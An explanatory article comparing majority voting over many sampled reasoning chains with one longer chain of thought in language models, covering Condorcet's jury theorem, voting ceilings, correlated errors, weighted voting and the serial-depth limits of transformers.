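# Majority voting over many reasoning chains versus one longer chain of reasoning

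## Two ways to spend more computation on one question

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can use more or less computation on the same question. Its weights are fixed after training, but the amount of text it writes before answering can vary, and more text takes more computation. Researchers call the computation used to answer a question test-time compute. In parallel scaling, an operator has the model answer the question many times independently and returns the most common answer. In serial scaling, which many papers call "sequential", the model reasons at greater length and answers once, with later steps building on earlier ones. Both methods raise accuracy on mathematics problems, but *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers have not agreed on how to divide a computation budget between them.

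### Tokens, chance and chains of thought

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. To continue a text, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. Software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. If the software always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding, the same question produces essentially the same text every time. Usually the software draws a token at random instead, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature T, a token with score z from the model has a probability proportional to exp(z/T). The draws concentrate on the highest-scoring tokens when T is low and spread over more tokens when T is high. T = 0 denotes greedy decoding.

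Small differences between attempts compound because each sampled token becomes part of the input for the next. If one attempt at a problem about a journey starts with the total distance and another starts with the second stop, they will do different calculations and may reach different answers.

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) defines a chain of thought as a series of intermediate reasoning steps, which the model writes out before giving its answer. Suppose a car park holds three cars, two more arrive, and a model is asked how many are there now. Without a chain of thought, it writes "5". With one, it first writes that there were three cars, that two more arrived, and that 3 + 2 = 5. Wei and colleagues obtained such chains by placing eight worked examples in the prompt. This alone gave PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion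 parameters, the best accuracy recorded at the time on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems.

### Voting over many chains

Later in 2022 an overlapping group at Google replaced the single greedy chain with a vote. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, called the method self-consistency. Software samples n chains of thought from the same prompt at a temperature above zero. A parser then reads the final answer off each chain, typically whatever follows the words "The answer is", and ignores the reasoning that led there. Last comes a count, and the method returns the most common answer. In symbols, if chain i ends in the answer aᵢ, the method returns the a that maximises

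Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a),

where 1(aᵢ = a) equals 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they differ. "Majority vote" is the usual name, though a loose one: with 40 chains an answer can win on 12 votes if no rival gets more than 11.

One of their examples asks for the distance between two stops that a cyclist, Henry, makes on a 60-mile trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. With greedy decoding, PaLM subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40, ignoring the second stop. One sampled chain computed 60 − 20 − 15 = 25. Another placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20, which also gives 25. Wang and colleagues conjectured that correct chains generally tend to reach the same answer even when their steps differ, while incorrect chains tend to reach different answers. The method depends on this conjecture. When a model's errors lead to the same wrong answer, the vote selects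 that answer, and sampling more chains does not correct it.

On GSM8K, the conjecture held often enough that sampling 40 chains per question raised PaLM's accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4%, with no additional training or labeled data. Across Wang and colleagues' tests, five or ten chains usually produced most of the gain. They also tried weighting each vote by the probability the model assigned to its chain, adjusted for length, and got 74.1%, so the plain count did no worse. The more chains agreed on the winning answer, the more likely it was to be correct, so the winner's share of the vote is a rough measure of confidence.

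Majority voting needs answers that software can test for equality, so a question must end in a number, a letter or a yes or no. Two chains that both end in "25" agree, but two essays almost never match. Mirzaei (2026) observes in *Sample More, Reflect Less* that on a summary or a piece of prose "there is no majority to take".

PaLM is long out of date, but the procedure is still used. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard way to spend test-time compute as drawing independent samples, then taking the majority answer, or the best attempt if a verifier (a procedure that can tell correct answers from wrong ones) is available.

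In 2022, Wang and colleagues compared forty chains with a single chain of ordinary length, so the forty chains used roughly forty times as much text. They didn't test whether one chain forty times as long would have done better. That was hardly a practical question then, since nobody had a good way to get a model to write such a long chain.

### Making one chain longer

The simplest way to get a longer chain is to ask for it. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima et al., 2022) added the sentence "Let's think step by step" after the question, without any worked examples, and raised a GPT-3 model's accuracy on GSM8K from 10.4% to 40.7%. A second prompt, "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", then extracted the final number. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, step-by-step prompting lowered accuracy from 68.8% to 64.6%.

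However, instructions control length poorly. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) told their model how many tokens it could use, but it could not reliably count them. When they limited the number of steps instead, the model wrote fewer but longer steps, and the total number of tokens hardly changed.

Their own solution, budget forcing, changes the text directly. These models write a special marker when the reasoning ends and the answer begins. To lengthen a chain, the software blocks that marker and inserts the word "Wait", and the model has to continue from there. To shorten one, it inserts the marker early. In their example, the model counts the letter r in "raspberry", gets two and starts to end its reasoning. The software adds "Wait", and the model goes through the word again and gets three. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students,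 forcing raised accuracy from 50% to 57%. The test has only thirty problems, so this means two more solved, and the gain levelled off by the time the software had blocked the marker six times. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) reports that appending "Wait" barely changed the answer on most problems, and that on some the model switched back and forth between answers.

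What made long chains ordinary was reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model produces attempts and an algorithm makes the better-scoring ones more likely. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the procedure in detail. The Chinese company began with a base model and had it write 16 attempts at each question. A simple program scored every attempt on whether the final answer was correct and whether the text followed the required format. The algorithm then compared each attempt's reward r with those of its group, using the quantity

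A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation,

and adjusted the model to make attempts with a positive A more probable and those with a negative A less so.

The reward contained no term for length, but the chains still grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, and began to include checks of earlier steps and switches to a different approach. At one point in training, the word "wait" suddenly became much more frequent, the same word that Muennighoff and colleagues inserted by hand. Average single-attempt accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. A vote over several of these long chains raised accuracy to 86.7%, so voting can add to the gains from longer chains. Training also combines the two methods, since the model learns to write one long chain from comparisons among many parallel ones.

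A model trained this way is called a reasoning model. By July 2026, reasoning models were a standard part of new releases, according to *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* (Raschka, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, for instance, came with five or six settings for how much reasoning to do. Such settings can greatly affect output length. *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that turning on extended thinking made the output of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet 10 to 20 times as long in Epoch AI's benchmark runs. The AI industry has adopted test-time scaling mainly through long chains learned by reinforcement learning, according to *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026).

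### Equal compute

A fair comparison between voting and longer reasoning has to give both methods the same number of tokens. Mirzaei illustrates this with rough figures. One chain of thought might take 300 tokens, while three rounds in which the model criticises and rewrites its answer might take 1,600. If the rewritten answer is better, the criticism may have helped, or the model may just have benefited from generating five times as much text. Mirzaei therefore counts every token the model generates for a question, across all its attempts, and compares methods at the same total.

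For n chains with an average length of L tokens, that total is

C ≈ nL.

A budget of 64,000 tokens allows 64 chains of 1,000 tokens, 8 chains of 8,000, or one chain of 64,000. With the total fixed, doubling the length of the chains halves their number. In most experiments that compare the two methods, equal compute means an equal total number of tokens. Token count is also a good measure of monetary cost, since commercial providers charge by the token.

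The token count nL only approximates the computation involved. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which compare each new token with every token before it. The thousandth token of a chain requires about a thousand comparisons and the hundred-thousandth about a hundred thousand, so a chain of L tokens requires roughly L²/2 in all. Splitting a fixed number of tokens among n chains divides this part of the work by n. Each token also requires a fixed amount of computation regardless of its position. In short chains this fixed part dominates, which is why nL works as well as it does. As Mirtaheri and colleagues note, the quadratic growth means that serial scaling takes more computation per token, so an experiment that matches only token counts somewhat favors the long chain.

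### Cost and waiting time

Two methods that use the same amount of computation can take very different amounts of time to return an answer. Parallel chains can run simultaneously on separate hardware, so the vote is ready as soon as the slowest chain ends. A single chain must be generated in order because each token depends on those before it. *ThreadWeaver* (2025) measures the delay as the number of tokens on the longest thread. By this measure, the delay is one whole chain, or about L tokens, for self-consistency and the entire token budget for a single chain.

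The table shows this for a budget of one million tokens, assuming that the hardware can run all the chains at once and that each chain grows at a constant 100 tokens per second.

| Chains (n) | Tokens per chain (L) | Comparisons with earlier tokens (nL²/2) | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 million | 10 seconds |
| 10 | 100,000 | 50 billion | 17 minutes |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 500 billion | 2 hours 47 minutes |

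*Agents on Rails* (Kryukov, Petrov and Baygeldin, 2026) tested a range of AI models on the same programming tasks at default and maximum effort. At maximum effort, the total cost across all models rose from $2,250 to about $4,100, and the runs took about twice as long. Providers can spend more to get an answer sooner by running parts of the work in parallel. Raschka describes a GPT-5.6 setting called Ultra, which uses about the same reasoning effort as the highest ordinary setting but divides the work among four subagents to finish sooner.

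A single chain also has to fit in the model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can process at once. When Muennighoff and colleagues allowed their model up to 512 reasoning steps, it exceeded the window on 12 of the 30 AIME problems, and accuracy dropped sharply. Majority voting can use more text in total than one window holds, because each chain only has to fit in its own window.

### A question without an answer key

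Both methods can also be applied to questions outside mathematics. Suppose someone asks an AI system whether it is wrong for parents to select embryos for intelligence, and offers to pay for a million tokens. The system could produce a thousand short verdicts in ten seconds, with perhaps 640 saying "wrong" and 360 "not wrong". Or it could spend close to three hours on one deliberation the length of several books, similar to the "long reflection" that some philosophers recommend to humanity before it makes irreversible decisions. Wang and colleagues could show that voting helped on GSM8K because every problem had a known answer, but nobody has an answer key for embryo selection. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) offers a rule of thumb that extra test-time compute helps most where someone can objectively verify the solution, and also tends to help on tasks that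 take people a long time. The two parts of this rule conflict for contested moral questions, which have occupied people for centuries but whose answers no test suite or proof checker can confirm. It is therefore unclear what the 640 votes would measure, or whether the three hours would lead to a better verdict or just a longer defence of the one the system would have given anyway.

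## How a majority vote behaves as samples are added

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet published a theorem about how often a jury reaches the correct verdict. It is the usual reason for expecting more votes to give better answers, and its conditions explain why extra votes often stop improving a language model's answers.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

Suppose n people vote on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct, and n is odd so there are no ties. Condorcet's jury theorem requires competence, meaning that each voter is correct with a probability p greater than 1/2, and independence, meaning that whether one voter is correct doesn't change the probability that another is. If both conditions hold, the majority's chance of being correct increases with n and approaches 1. Voters may differ in accuracy, as Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) point out in *A latent dimension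 of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, but a single p keeps the formulas short.

The probability that exactly k of the n voters are correct is C(n,k) pᵏ(1−p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n. The majority is therefore correct with probability

P(n) = Σ C(n,k) pᵏ(1−p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over all k greater than n/2.

For p = 0.6, this is 60% with one voter, 65% with three, 75% with 11 and 98% with 101.

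Liu (2026), in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, uses a formula for each step that also explains why the curve rises. Two more voters can change the result only if the existing majority leads by a single vote. Take a jury of 2m+1. If m+1 of its members are correct, the newcomers overturn a correct verdict when both of them are wrong. If only m are correct, the newcomers overturn a wrong verdict when both are right. The difference between the probabilities of these two events is

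P(2m+3) − P(2m+1) = C(2m+1, m+1) · [p(1−p)]ᵐ⁺¹ · (2p−1).

For any p strictly between 0 and 1, every factor except the last is positive, so the change has the same sign as 2p−1. Each added pair therefore raises the majority's chance of being correct when p is above 1/2 and lowers it when p is below 1/2. In the second case, that chance approaches 0 as pairs are added. For example, a jury of 101 people who are each right 40% of the time reaches the correct verdict only 2% of the time.

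*Odds Law* (2026) applies Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average of independent draws strays from its expected value. It finds that when each sample is right with probability p above 1/2, the majority of n samples is wrong with probability at most exp(−2n(p−1/2)²), a bound that falls exponentially as n grows. When p is below 1/2, the same expression bounds the probability that the majority is right.

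A divided jury can still be very reliable. If each juror is independently right with probability p > 1/2, then as the jury grows, the majority becomes almost certain to be right while the minority's share of the votes approaches 1−p. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that among 20 independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is correct in more than 99.999% of cases, yet there are at least two advisers on each side in about 61% of cases. A narrow margin is weaker evidence than a wide one, because each extra vote of margin multiplies the odds that the majority is right by p/(1−p). If 14 advisers with p = 0.7 split 8 to 6, the majority has an 84.5% chance of being correct. Drawing such conclusions from a split requires knowing that p is above 1/2 for the question at hand.

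### The modal answer and the voting ceiling

Samples from one model satisfy the independence condition almost perfectly. The software generates each chain with fresh random draws, so on a given question the outcome of one chain does not affect the next. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, checked whether anything else links samples from the same session, using five sessions in which a model attempted each problem 256 times. The model's success rate on a given problem barely changed between sessions, so the correlation between attempts was about 0.0007.

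The competence condition is the one that fails. A model's chance of being right varies by question. It may be right 95% of the time on one question and 5% on another, and adding votes pushes these rates towards 100% and 0%.

Many questions have more than two possible answers, so the correct answer can win with well under half the votes if the wrong votes are split among several answers. *Which Answers Agree?* (Gui, Chen and Shen, 2026) gives an example with 20 sampled answers to one question, eight of them correct. A vote among nine of the 20, drawn at random, is correct 20.5% of the time if the 12 wrong answers are all the same and 97.8% of the time if they are all different. Accuracy per sample is 40% in both cases.

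So voting succeeds in the long run if the correct answer is the modal answer, the one the model gives most often. This takes only a few lines to prove. Fix a question, let p(a) be the probability that a chain ends in answer a, and suppose that one answer, a*, has a higher probability than any other. By the law of large numbers, each answer's share of the votes approaches p(a) as the number of samples grows. Beyond some point a* therefore has the largest share and keeps it, so the vote converges on a*. Accuracy on this question tends to 1 if a* is correct and to 0 if a* is wrong. Averaged over a set of questions, accuracy tends to

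the share of questions on which the modal answer is correct.

This limit is the voting ceiling, which Bay and Yearick call the modal ceiling. It does not depend on the number of samples. It can change only if the probabilities p(a) change, for instance with a different model, prompt or length of reasoning.

Li and Long (2026), in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, describe voting as a "mode amplifier", because it strengthens whichever answer leads. They prove that if a wrong answer with probability u leads the correct one with probability v, then n votes return the correct answer with probability at most

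[1 − (√u − √v)²]ⁿ.

Suppose a model gives a particular wrong answer 50% of the time and the correct answer 30% of the time. A majority vote over 100 samples is then right at most 8% of the time, compared with 30% for a single sample.

Unlike the accuracy of a majority vote, coverage, the share of questions on which at least one sample is correct, can only rise as samples are added. If each sample is correct with probability s, at least one of n samples is correct with probability 1 − (1−s)ⁿ. A correct answer that the model gives only 1% of the time has a 95% chance of appearing in 300 samples, but it will almost never win the vote. A system needs a verifier, such as a proof checker, to pick it out. Coverage can be misleading on multiple-choice tests, because a model that guesses at random among four options will soon hit the right one.

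### How many samples identify the leading answer

A vote over a small number of samples may miss the modal answer by chance. To estimate how many samples are enough, let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities of the two most common answers, and let δ = p₁ − p₂ be the lead. Each sample changes the difference between their vote counts by +1 with probability p₁, by −1 with probability p₂, and otherwise by 0. The change has a mean of δ and a variance of p₁ + p₂ − δ². After n samples, the difference in votes therefore has

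mean nδ and standard deviation √(n(p₁ + p₂ − δ²)).

If the mean is at least two standard deviations above zero, the leading answer is ahead of its rival about 98% of the time. This requires nδ ≥ 2√(n(p₁ + p₂ − δ²)), or

n ≥ 4(p₁ + p₂ − δ²)/δ².

When both probabilities are near one half, p₁ + p₂ is close to 1 and δ² is small, so the condition simplifies to about 4/(p₁ − p₂)².

| Probabilities of the two leading answers | Lead | Samples needed |
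|---|---|---|
| 0.60 and 0.40 | 20 points | 96 |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 10 points | 396 |
| 0.52 and 0.48 | 4 points | 2,496 |
| 0.25 and 0.15 | 10 points | 156 |

Halving the lead roughly quadruples the number of samples needed. The last row shows that a 10-point lead is easier to detect when the remaining votes are spread over other answers, because fewer samples go to the top two answers, so the difference between them fluctuates less.

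The calculation uses a normal approximation and considers only one rival. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves a bound that holds exactly and covers all rivals. With m possible answers and a lead of γ over the runner-up, n votes return the modal answer with probability at least

1 − (m−1)·exp(−nγ²/2).

The proof applies Hoeffding's inequality to the vote difference between the leader and each rival, then adds up the probabilities of failure for all m−1 rivals. For two answers and a 10-point lead, the bound requires about 750 samples to guarantee the same probability of the leader winning that the approximation gives at 400. Both sample counts grow with the inverse square of the lead.

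When one answer is far ahead, a few votes are enough to identify it, which is consistent with Wang and colleagues' finding that five or ten chains produced most of the gain. In the embryo selection example imagined earlier, the 640 to 360 split is a lead of about nine standard deviations, so the leading verdict is almost certainly the one the model gives more often, though this doesn't show that the verdict is right.

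### Accuracy that rises and then falls

As votes are added, accuracy on a single two-answer question moves in only one direction. Average accuracy over a set of questions can reverse direction, because accuracy rises on some questions and falls on others at different rates. Suppose each sample is right with probability 0.8 on 60% of the questions in a test, and with probability 0.48 on the other 40%. The formula for P(n) gives the following accuracies.

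| Votes | Questions with p = 0.8 | Questions with p = 0.48 | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| 11 | 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.77 |
| 101 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| 1,001 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.64 |
| 10,001 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.60 |

In the larger group of questions, the correct answer leads by 60 points, so a few votes settle them. In the smaller group, a wrong answer leads by just four points, so it wins reliably only after thousands of votes. The first added votes therefore raise accuracy a lot in the larger group and lower it only slightly in the smaller one. Overall accuracy peaks at around 15 votes, because after that the larger group has almost nothing left to gain while the smaller group continues to lose accuracy.

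The voting ceiling here is 0.60, since the modal answer is correct on 60% of the questions. As votes are added, accuracy is above this "ceiling" for most of the way and eventually falls to it. Past roughly 520 votes, majority voting is less accurate than a single sample.

Such reversals also occur in practice. Liu cites an earlier experiment in which the voting accuracy of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, rose and then fell on multiple-choice physics questions. Liu also constructs five sets of two-answer questions on which a single vote is 75% accurate. As votes are added, accuracy stays constant in one set, drops quickly in another, and in a third dips before recovering to exceed its starting value, so nobody can predict the effect of more votes from average accuracy alone. With J labeled answers per question, the data determine voting accuracy only for up to J votes, unless one assumes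 something about how difficulty is distributed.

### Measured plateaus

In most published experiments, voting accuracy rises, then levels off well below coverage. Bay and Yearick analyzed two sets of samples that other researchers had released. The first contained 256 attempts by Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, at each of the 500 competition problems in MATH-500. Single samples were right about 27% of the time. Voting raised accuracy to 45% by about 64 samples, and it changed little after that. Coverage reached 88%. The second set contained up to 10,000 attempts per problem on GSM8K, the grade-school maths test. For the larger Llama-3-8B, coverage was essentially complete but voting levelled off at 87%, so on about an eighth of the problems the correct answer appeared among the samples but another answer got more votes.

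| Model | Questions | Samples per question | One sample | Vote | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | MATH-500 | 256 | 27% | 45% | 88% |
| Llama-3-8B | GSM8K | 10,000 | 77% | 87% | 100% |
| Llama-3-70B | GSM8K | 10,000 | 93% | 97% | 100% |

On MATH-500, the correct answer had a probability above one half on only 20% of the problems. Voting got another 25% right even though the correct answer received a minority of the votes, because the wrong votes were split among several answers. A two-answer version of the theorem would have considerably underestimated voting's accuracy.

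These models are small and date from 2024. The gap between voting and coverage is smaller for the stronger ones, but it persists in newer models. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) tested three open reasoning models, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking and an 8-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1, on 150 questions from mathematics contests held in 2025 and 2026. With 16 samples per question, the models averaged 78.4% accuracy with voting and 87.7% coverage. When the vote was wrong, the correct answer was among the 16 samples 43% of the time.

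Ma and Zhang also drew eight further answers from the same model and replaced the winner of the vote if enough of them agreed on a different answer. When seven or eight had to agree, the winner was never replaced. When only five or six had to agree, replacements were rare and corrected few errors. The further answers mostly repeated the original result. Running programs written by the model worked better. With six out of eight programs in agreement, the programs corrected about 2.6 errors per 100 cases and introduced none.

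Gui and colleagues measured how much additional votes improve accuracy, using 80 stored answers per question on SuperGPQA, a multiple-choice test covering 285 graduate disciplines. They tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and gpt-oss-20b, the latter at three settings of reasoning effort. Going from nine votes to 17 raised accuracy by between 0.19 and 0.56 percentage points. Increasing the reasoning effort, which changed the distribution of answers, raised accuracy far more. With nine votes, gpt-oss-20b scored 39.1% at low effort and 47.7% at high effort, though the longer chains also used more compute.

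### When voting backfires

A majority vote can raise average accuracy even when it lowers the chance of a correct answer on most questions. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) tested two older models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each, and drew at least 64 samples per question. A vote over 64 samples was less likely to be correct than a single sample on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

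Both results can hold because the gains and losses differ in size. If the correct answer has a probability of 20% and a wrong answer is more likely, voting can lower accuracy on that question by at most 20 points. If the correct answer is the most likely one, at 45%, voting can raise accuracy by up to 55 points, nearly enough to offset three losses of 20 points. With four options and accuracy not far above the 25% expected from guessing, it is unsurprising that the correct answer trails a wrong one on most questions.

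Qwen's average gain is also less certain than it looks. Bahuguna used 47 of the questions to form hypotheses and held back the other 151 to test them. On those 151, Qwen's votes and its single samples were both 31.8% accurate. Llama still gained about five points from voting.

Stronger models get more of these questions right, but their most common answer can still be wrong. On MATH-500, Li and Long took nine samples per problem from OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini (2025) and from Qwen2.5-7B. A wrong answer got more votes than the correct one on 28.4% of problems for gpt-4.1-mini and 27.2% for Qwen. For each model, the correct answer appeared at least once but lost on 6.6% of all problems. On the other problems where a wrong answer won, the correct answer never appeared. They limited each chain to 1,024 tokens, which is short for competition problems, so longer chains might have done better.

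The level of agreement does not reliably reveal these errors. Wang and colleagues found that answers with more agreement were more likely to be correct, and agreement is a useful guide on many benchmarks. But on the GPQA Diamond questions where Llama-3-8B's samples agreed most, the leading answer was correct only 28.6% of the time, slightly above chance and less often than on the questions where they agreed least. The corresponding figure for Qwen was 52.5%. Bahuguna does not explain why agreement is a poor guide here.

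### Uneven difficulty and correlated errors

Additional votes can help less than expected for three reasons, which papers often discuss in similar terms. First, if the model's most common answer to a question is wrong, that limits what voting can achieve on the question, even when the samples are perfectly independent. Second, the model's success rate varies from question to question, which affects the shape of the average accuracy curve. Third, when the voters are different models, their errors are correlated if they tend to fail on the same questions.

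In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the agreement among wrong samples a stable preference for one wrong answer can explain. For each question, they estimated the model's preferences among wrong answers from some runs, simulated independent votes with those preferences, and compared the simulated agreement with that in a held-out run. For five open-weight models, the simulation reproduced nearly all of the agreement on GPQA Diamond and the AIME. For OpenAI's GPT-4.1, it reproduced 81–93% on GPQA Diamond and 59–78% on the AIME. The GPT-4.1 samples were collected differently, so it is unclear whether the remainder reflects the model or the collection procedure. Wrong samples therefore agree mostly because each is drawn independently from a distribution that favors the same mistake.

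Uneven difficulty can look like dependence between samples. Pick a question at random from a benchmark and sample two answers. If the first is correct, the question is probably an easy one, so the second is likely to be correct too. Bay and Yearick put this correlation, ρ, at between 0.4 and 0.6 in the logs of up to 10,000 attempts per problem. Survey statisticians have a formula for how many independent observations n correlated ones are worth,

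n_eff = n / (1 + (n−1)ρ),

and as n grows this approaches 1/ρ. With ρ near 0.5, ten thousand answers to one question are worth about two observations for someone who wants to estimate a model's average accuracy on the benchmark. Such a person should test more questions. The result does not mean that a vote on one question has only two effective voters, since on that question the samples are independent.

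Differences in difficulty also explain why coverage climbs so slowly. If every question were equally hard, the share of questions without a correct sample would shrink exponentially as samples were added. In a realistic mixture, the easy questions get a correct sample early and the hard ones remain. Bay and Yearick show that under a standard model of difficulty, the unsolved share shrinks only as a power of the number of samples, n^(−α). If α is 0.5, halving it takes four times as many samples.

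When different models vote, errors on the same question really can be correlated. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, assembled nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each classified 1,000 pairs of sentences according to whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli counted a label as an error when it differed from the majority choice of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. Entering this into the same formula gives

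9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18,

so the nine models were worth about two independent voters. With this level of correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only about 2.6.

The panel was right on 72.0% of the pairs, barely more than the best single model's 71.8%. In a simulation where the models kept their individual error rates but erred independently, the majority was right about 94% of the time. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, while fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine gave the same label, they were correct 90.9% of the time, compared with a theoretical 99.99% for independent voters of similar accuracy.

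Kohli selected a third of the pairs from those on which the human annotators disagreed most, so some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings that a narrow majority of people rejected. But when the simulation accounted for human disagreement, that disagreement explained only a small part of the shortfall. A separate test, on choosing the better of two responses, again gave about two effective votes. The models also shared a bias towards the label "contradiction".

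Sampling from several models instead of one therefore doesn't restore Condorcet's conditions. Adding a second model can help when it makes different mistakes, but the combination has to be compared with the better model alone. When Ma and Zhang let one model's answers override another's vote, weaker models sometimes improved, but no combination clearly beat the stronger of the two models voting alone.

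### Weighting and ranking the votes

A plain vote counts only each chain's final answer. If some feature of the chains distinguishes correct from incorrect ones, using it to give likely correct chains more weight can raise the accuracy that the vote approaches as samples are added. Let p(a) be the probability that a chain ends in answer a, and w(a) the average weight of the chains that do. By the argument used for the plain vote, a weighted vote converges on the answer with the largest p(a)·w(a). If the correct answer has a probability of 40% and a wrong one 50%, the correct answer can win only if its chains' average weight is more than 1.25 times that of the wrong answer's chains.

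*Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) derives the weight of each chain's vote from the probability the model gives to "yes" when asked whether that chain's answer is correct. Across nine models and four benchmarks, a plain vote needed 18.6 samples on average to match a weighted vote over 10, so weighting reduced the number of samples by 46%. When both methods used 10 samples, weighted voting was only 1.1% more accurate in relative terms, which would raise an accuracy of 70% to about 70.8%.

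A confidence score can help a vote only if it distinguishes between answers to the same question. Taubenfeld and colleagues illustrate this with a model that is right 95% of the time on easy questions and 5% on hard ones, and that reports these figures as its confidence. The scores are perfectly calibrated, but every answer to a given question gets the same weight, so the result of the vote doesn't change. In their experiments, the best score ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one to the same question 62% of the time, against 50% for chance. The other three scores did so 52% to 59% of the time and gave smaller gains. One of them was the probability of the whole chain, which had not helped in Wang and colleagues' tests.

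Some measures of confidence do not separate correct chains from incorrect ones on the same question. Bahuguna tested one such measure, comparing the probability that Qwen2.5-7B gave to the option letter at the end of its chain with that of the next most likely letter. Even in chains that disagreed with the majority, the chosen letter was typically several hundred million times as probable as the runner-up. By that stage the chain has already stated its conclusion, so the letter follows almost automatically.

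A learned ranking can combine several weak signals. Marina, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking*, trained a small model on questions with known answers to rank the candidate answers. Its inputs were each answer's vote count, length and closeness in meaning to the other answers, and the coherence and similarity of the chains behind it. With 99 samples per question from Llama-3.1-8B, ranking improved on voting by a relative 3.6% on MATH-500 and by 6.8% and 8.0% on two factual-knowledge tests. On PopQA, one of the factual tests, ranking 18 samples gave higher accuracy than a vote over 99.

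More elaborate weighting helped less in Kohli's panel of nine models. Established methods that estimate each judge's reliability closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent voters, even with access to the correct labels. If most of the judges make the same mistake, there are few correct votes to weight more heavily.

All of these methods choose among answers that the model has already produced. In Ma and Zhang's tests, 57% of the wrong votes came from sets of 16 samples that did not contain the correct answer. Weighting or ranking those samples could not have corrected the result, even with a perfect verifier. Further sampling might have produced the correct answer, but a vote would return it only if the model reached it more often than any other answer.

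## What a long chain can compute that a vote over short chains cannot

A chain of thought can miss the correct answer because it ends before the calculation does. If every chain is too short, the votes are guesses, and collecting more of them does not help. This happens with problems that have serial dependence, in which one step needs the result of an earlier one.

### Steps that have to wait

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) uses Sudoku to illustrate serial dependence. In an easy puzzle, a solver can fill in many of the blanks independently. In a hard one, each blank depends on others, so the solver has to work through a long sequence of deductions. A stack of easy puzzles may take as much total work as one hard puzzle, but adding more solvers speeds up only the stack of easy ones.

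Some calculations look more serial than they are. Adding up 1,024 numbers one at a time takes 1,023 steps, because each addition after the first uses the previous total. But if 512 people each add one pair, 256 of them then add pairs of the results, and so on, the total is ready after ten rounds. There are still 1,023 additions, but those within each round happen at the same time.

### Layers as a limit on serial work

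A transformer produces each token by running the text so far through a stack of layers once, which researchers call a forward pass. Each layer works on all the tokens at the same time but has to wait for the layer below it. A longer or harder question gives every layer more to do in parallel but doesn't add layers, so the number of consecutive steps behind each token hardly changes.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, put numbers on this limit. They break a forward pass down into elementary operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, and count the longest sequence in which each operation waits for the one before. For Google's Gemma 3 models, they calculate that this sequence has at most 4,490 operations in the smallest version and 11,662 in the largest. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026),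 in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, count in a similar way and give an approximate formula for a standard transformer that represents each token by w numbers and reads a text of S tokens:

depth ≈ layers × (4⌈log₂ w⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17),

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The logarithms come from adding numbers in pairs, as in the example above. For a model with 60 layers and w = 8,192, lengthening the text from a thousand tokens to a million raises the depth from 4,740 to 5,340, or by 13%.

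A chain of thought gets past the limit on consecutive steps in a single pass because the model feeds each sampled token back in at its first layer. It can write down an intermediate result in one pass and build on it in the next, so a chain of 1,000 tokens allows up to about 1,000 times as many consecutive steps as a single pass. A vote over 1,000 separate one-token answers uses as many tokens, but apart from the final count it allows no more consecutive steps than a single pass.

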